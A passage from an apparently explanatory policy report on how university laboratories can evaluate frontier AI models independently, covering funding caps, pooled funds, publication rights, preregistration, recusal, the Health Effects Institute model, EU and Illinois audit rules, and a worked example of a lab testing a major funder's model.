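| HELM and the Transparency Index | Stanford HAI hosts both, with support from Google, IBM and others | Developers, for closed models; the index can use public documents | The researchers | Some have had company jobs or shares | Members can leave HAI; developers can refuse access | Industry support added financial tests; no sign of changed scores |
| AI Index | Google, OpenAI, public and charitable funders | Mostly public data and data partners | Stanford HAI, with company staff on the steering committee | Some committee members work for AI companies | Funders can withdraw | None known; it criticised Google and OpenAI |
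| Chatbot Arena | Investors, and now the companies it ranks | Developers supply many of the models | Arena; developers could choose which version to release | Shares and sales | Large customers can leave | Yes: private testing and unequal data favoured large developers |
| Kolter's roles | Carnegie Mellon, Gray Swan and Bosch employ or engage him | OpenAI, for his committee's work | Depends on the role | A founder's interest in Gray Swan | Depends on the role | None known; his OpenAI committee delayed releases |
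| Stanford Internet Observatory | Mainly foundations, with some public money | Largely public material | The researchers | Little apparent financial stake | Politicians and people who sue | It stopped election research; no sign of changed results |
| Singapore's institute | The government | Nobody, for open-weight models | The institute and its government partners | Continued public funding | The government | None known |
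| India's institute | The government | Developers, for closed models | Varies between university groups | Continued public funding | The government | None known |
| UK AISI and Oxford | Largely the government | Mostly nobody, in the 2025 study | The researchers, some of them government staff | Some held posts at both institutions | Ministers | None known |

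## What arrangements would make a university evaluator credible?

A university laboratory is a credible evaluator if it can publish a damaging result about a company, or about a system its own government uses, without endangering its staff's jobs. No single safeguard achieves this. A laboratory that takes no company money may still depend on a company for access to its models, and a guaranteed right to publish does not remove the conflict of interest when a lead researcher owns shares in the company.

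Most proposed AI safeguards come from older professions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) drew on financial auditing, aviation and computer security to design a system of outside audits for AI developers. Some of the paper's contributors work for groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from a law requiring more evaluation. But several of the paper's proposed rules would restrict those groups too, and the contributors admit where the evidence is thin.

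### Limits on funders

Public disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, and it helps readers see who pays and what the evaluators stand to gain. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that auditors paid directly by their clients may do better work when the terms of the audit are public. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that a developer supplies 40% of a laboratory's budget still can't tell how much to discount the laboratory's findings. She also can't see which awkward questions the team decided not to ask, and the history of drug trials suggests that the choice of questions matters a great deal.

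A cap on any one funder's share goes further, because it limits who pays and who can punish the evaluators. Other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. These figures are conventions, so they are weak evidence that 9% is safe and 16% is not. They would also be hard to apply to AI, because an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

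A university can meet a funding cap more easily because it has many other sources of income, but the cap has to apply to the laboratory. A $4 million gift is 0.4% of a university's $1 billion annual research budget, but it could pay for 40% of one laboratory's budget.

Several sponsors pay into a pooled fund and a third party chooses the evaluators, so no sponsor can directly reward a friendly laboratory or punish a critical one. Brundage and colleagues list ways to raise the money, including a levy on developers, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of risk because it pays when something goes wrong, but it has much less reason to care about harms that nobody can claim for, such as slightly worse advice to millions of people.

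Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well these arrangements work and don't recommend any one of them. A pool can also fail if its sponsors choose the people who run it, or if a large sponsor leaves.

### Publication and registration

A contract signed before anyone knows the results can guarantee the evaluator's right to publish them. It might give the developer 30 days to correct factual errors and request narrow redactions, but no veto over publication. Universities have an advantage here because many already refuse to give sponsors a veto. But the right has to cover evidence as well as conclusions, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed.

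Developers and evaluators usually negotiate these contracts privately, one at a time. If one university insists on publishing, the developer can go to another that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms for the whole field. Such terms can prevent this only if nearly every competent evaluator adopts them, and they can't force a developer to come back after a harsh report.

*Registration* means writing down the questions, the measurements and the standard for success before running a test. It makes selective publication much easier to spot. If a team runs 20 tests and reports only the 15 that the model passed, every sentence in the paper may be true, but a reader with the registered plan would notice that five tests were missing.

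Brundage and colleagues call registration an accepted best practice in science. The team could leave a sealed, dated copy of its test plan with a library or journal and open it when the results come out, so that the developer can't prepare its model for the tests. Registration is less suited to an open-ended search for faults, so researchers should still try to break the model in unplanned ways and report which findings came from that work.

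### Shares, jobs and recusal

Limits on shareholding address evaluators' financial conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclosed them. They make this exception because the field is small and many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

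The proposal leaves out shares in the developer's rivals, and a university should probably apply the same rule to those.

Universities can also require *recusal*, meaning that someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in the work. The rule has to cover the evaluators' supervisors too, such as a department head who advises the developer. It helps if he promises not to read a student's draft, but he may still influence her next job.

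Financial auditors often have to wait before working for a company they audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar waiting periods for moves between auditor and company, either way, with exceptions for recent employees who advise on a narrow technical question. A two-year wait would be reasonable for a professor with a permanent post, but it could rule out many of the best jobs in the field for a student whose funding ends in June, and she might sensibly refuse to join the evaluation.

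These rules are common in finance and computer security. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. Signing takes little effort, and requiring it would suit universities, where a researcher's reputation depends heavily on work published under her name.

### Guaranteed access and political protection

A legal right of access would stop a developer from punishing critics by denying them access. Few evaluators have this right today. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but a careless auditor could treat a legitimate secret as evidence of a fault.

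Even with a strong right of access, evaluators may not know what to ask for, while the company's employees know where the important documents are. If the company also chooses its evaluators, it can satisfy the law by choosing undemanding ones. Researchers not chosen by any company would still need a safe harbour to test public models.

Protecting an evaluator from political reprisal is harder. Tenure protects a professor's job, but not her students' salaries. A laboratory can spread its funding across several countries, ask for grants several years in advance, and get a written promise that the university will pay its legal costs. Courts can also help, though a laboratory may lose most of its staff before a case ends.

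Government funders can also stop a study without alleging wrongdoing. In May 2026 environmental groups asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for records about a multi-year contract for a report on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats. They say the agency ended the contract abruptly and without public explanation (NYU Law, *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts*, 2026). The EPA may have had a good reason. If the contract had required the agency to publish its reason and pay for the current phase, outsiders could judge the decision, and an arbitrary cancellation would be more expensive.

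### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a US nonprofit, combines several of these safeguards. In 1977, Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, recalled in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the EPA and the companies distrusted each other, and that each side's research mostly served to defend its position. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up HEI as an independent body, and it opened in 1980.

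The EPA and the vehicle industry typically provide equal shares of core funding for the Health Effects Institute (HEI), according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. Twenty-four manufacturers were contributing when the GAO, a congressional watchdog, reviewed the institute in *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

*HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how the Health Effects Institute (HEI) limits its sponsors' role. Sponsors help set broad priorities in a five-year plan, but they don't select, oversee or evaluate the studies. A Research Committee of outside scientists publishes a call for applications on a chosen subject. A temporary panel judges the applications' scientific quality, the committee recommends the best, and HEI's board makes the final check. The committee then follows each study through progress reports and site visits.

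The Research Committee's work ends when the researchers submit their final report. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or guiding the study, then examines the study's strengths and weaknesses. This separation matters because people who chose a study and supervised it for three years have a reason to think it went well. HEI publishes the report and the Review Committee's commentary together, whether or not the sponsors like the findings.

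The sponsors keep some indirect influence, because the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board, though the board appoints both committees without their approval. HEI also refuses to recommend policies. According to Greenbaum, the board worried that if HEI took a position, people would read its later findings as a defense of that position.

The EPA, industry and Congress all called for HEI's reanalysis of two major air pollution studies, for which HEI had access to all the data. This suggests that the arrangement works, since opponents rarely agree on a referee unless they both expect a fair hearing. However, most of this account comes from HEI itself.

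HEI's accounts also show how a fund balanced between government and industry can tilt towards industry. EPA grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money supported the same programme, industry's share of the combined funding rose from 55% to 70%. The accounts don't explain the fall in EPA grants, which could reflect project timing.

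The EPA also paid HEI $5.1 million for energy research in the second year, more than twice as much as before, so the EPA's total payments rose. But that money came through contracts for energy research specifically, which probably gave HEI less freedom than its core funding did. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year.

### Could AI testing copy it?

Governments and AI developers could set up a similar institute fairly easily. Each side would pay half, a board would appoint separate selection and review committees, and universities would compete to conduct the studies. The institute would need a larger administrative budget than an ordinary grant programme. In the 2025 financial year, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies and $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, which is about 32 cents in oversight for every dollar of research.

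HEI's approach would work best for questions about AI in general. HEI mostly studies pollutants that come from many companies' vehicles, so a finding that ozone harms the heart doesn't single out one manufacturer. The same would be true of a study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, if it covered several developers' products. A report that one company's newest model helps people make weapons would give that company a much stronger reason to stop paying.

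HEI's process is also too slow for a test that a developer needs before releasing a model next month. An AI institute could choose several laboratories and agree on their contracts in advance, then assign one at random when a developer has a model ready. A separate committee could review the test in a week and publish a fuller commentary later. But unlike air pollution researchers, who can take their own samples, the laboratory would still depend on the developer for access to a closed model.

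The law required vehicle makers to test emissions, so they had a reason to want results the regulator would believe. In most places, AI developers have had no such reason, but this is starting to change.

### What European and Illinois rules require

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of outside experts to advise the officials who enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though officials may refuse the request.

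The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows professors, but not universities, to join the expert panel. Experts serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that people might reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant facts about close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

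These rules are strict about jobs and contracts but less clear about other ties. Experts must declare any shares they own, but the regulation does not expressly ban shareholding. A company grant to a professor's university might not count as her own contract. The Commission can appoint panel members to test models on its behalf, so its judgement about such ties could matter a lot.

The EU's code of practice covers evaluators that developers hire. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an independent external evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets.

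The code offers evaluators unusually good working conditions. Where appropriate, they should get access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is generally enough time for a test. Developers must not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the model for the next test. But the code's appendix on external evaluators doesn't give them a right to publish.

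A university laboratory could qualify as an evaluator under the code. The code's suggested qualifications for testing teams include a doctorate or a published, peer-reviewed evaluation method, both common in universities. The time allowed for finding an evaluator may be a bigger obstacle. A developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator if an early search fails, and the code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. Many universities would struggle to agree on a confidentiality contract in that time.

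From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set training size to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers several of the five tests:

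- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can require it to work on site and restrict note-taking.
- The lead auditor must sign the report, which lists the team's conflicts of interest.
- The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

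The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the company follows the law and its own published safety plan, but it also covers internal controls. An auditor might check whether a developer ran the biology tests it had promised, without running any itself. An accounting or law firm with technical advisers is at least as well suited to this work as a computer science department.

The Act doesn't exclude universities, but a university would need experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and would have to follow accepted auditing standards. It is less clear what counts as a financial interest, because the Act doesn't define the term. A university with a large endowment might be unable to audit Google if the term covers shares held through investment funds. If it covers only direct ownership, a laboratory that receives large gifts from a developer might be allowed to audit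 that developer.

Fines for breaking the Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company it covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer's reputation may therefore matter more than the fine.

### Should universities run pre-release tests?

Universities have plenty of competition for this work, though the field is still small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The table compares typical organisations, and individual ones can differ considerably.

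| Evaluator | Speed | Secure facilities | Independence | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Slow contracts and student timetables | Vary widely; open research is the norm | Many funders and tenure, but possible ties through gifts, shares and jobs | Departments last for decades; project teams often don't |
| Government institute | Fast once it has staff and agreements | Usually the best, including for classified work | Free of company pay, but exposed to ministers | Depends on the government's support |
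| Nonprofit | Fast, with specialist staff | Often relies on the developer's systems | No shareholders, but may need developers' access and a few donors | Vulnerable if a major donor leaves |
| Commercial auditor | Fast, with room to hire | Good at firms used to security work | Clients usually choose and pay it | Strong while clients keep buying |

Universities look weakest on speed and security, which matter most just before a release. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model. A university may also need to build a secure room that stands empty for most of the year.

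Universities are much better placed to develop testing methods, which outlast any one model. They could also check other evaluators' work by repeating some of their tests on models that are now public, or by examining whether a test measures what it is meant to. Brundage and colleagues want a body that sets standards for auditors and can take away their credentials. Professors who don't compete for audit contracts would be good advisers to that body.

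Some academics already work this way. A research group at Princeton helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluation organisations agree on common standards.

Withdrawing completely from pre-release testing would still be a mistake, because people who never test the newest models may design methods that no longer work on them. A university could instead lend specialists, such as virologists, to a nonprofit or government institute, which would provide secure facilities and be responsible for meeting the deadline. This would give academics some experience with new models without requiring every department to conduct audits.

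### An example: testing a major funder's model

Suppose a university laboratory has a budget of $10 million a year. An AI developer provides $4 million, federal agencies another $4 million, and the university and several foundations the remaining $2 million. The developer asks the laboratory to test its next model before release.

The laboratory should normally refuse, because relying on the gift for 40% of its income is almost certainly financial dependence under the EU code. But perhaps it has the only team that can run an important test. If it goes ahead, it begins by publishing the size of the gift. Readers then know about the conflict, but a harsh report could still cost the laboratory that income.

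The laboratory next adopts a 10% cap. If it can't replace the lost money, the most it can accept from the developer is:

developer's money = 10% × ($6 million + developer's money) = about $0.67 million

Its budget would shrink by a third, to $6.67 million. To avoid this, it wins $3 million from a pooled fund and accepts $1 million directly from the developer. The budget stays at $10 million, and the direct share is 10%.

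But the developer also provides a sixth of the pooled fund. If it left and the fund cut every grant equally, the laboratory would lose another $0.5 million, bringing its total exposure to $1.5 million, or 15%. If there is a 25% chance that a harsh report would drive the developer away, the expected loss has fallen from $1 million to $375,000. This is a big improvement, but the laboratory still has a financial reason to soften its reports.

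The pooled fund pays for the test whatever the result. The contract gives the developer 30 days to comment but no veto, and it lets the laboratory say when a redaction hides important evidence. Before starting, the team gives a journal a sealed plan for 200 tests. A professor who owns shares in the developer and a student applying for a job there both step aside. The developer promises 20 business days of deep access and agrees not to look at the team's questions.

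The federal agencies still provide 40% of the budget, as much as the developer once did. If the government relies on this model, officials may not welcome a bad report either. The university could promise to replace any federal funding the laboratory loses for a year, but it would need up to $4 million in reserve.

Finally, a second university repeats 20 of the 200 tests, chosen at random. If the first team softened five results, the second would have about a 41% chance of repeating at least one of them. Repeating 100 tests would raise the chance to about 97% but would cost much more. Neither check would reveal a dangerous ability that the first team never thought to test, or chose not to.

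The laboratory could reduce the remaining risk by designing the tests and letting a team that takes no money from the developer run them and write the report. It would still need someone else to review its choice of questions. It shouldn't test the developer's main rival instead, because the developer, its largest corporate funder, would gain from a harsh report.
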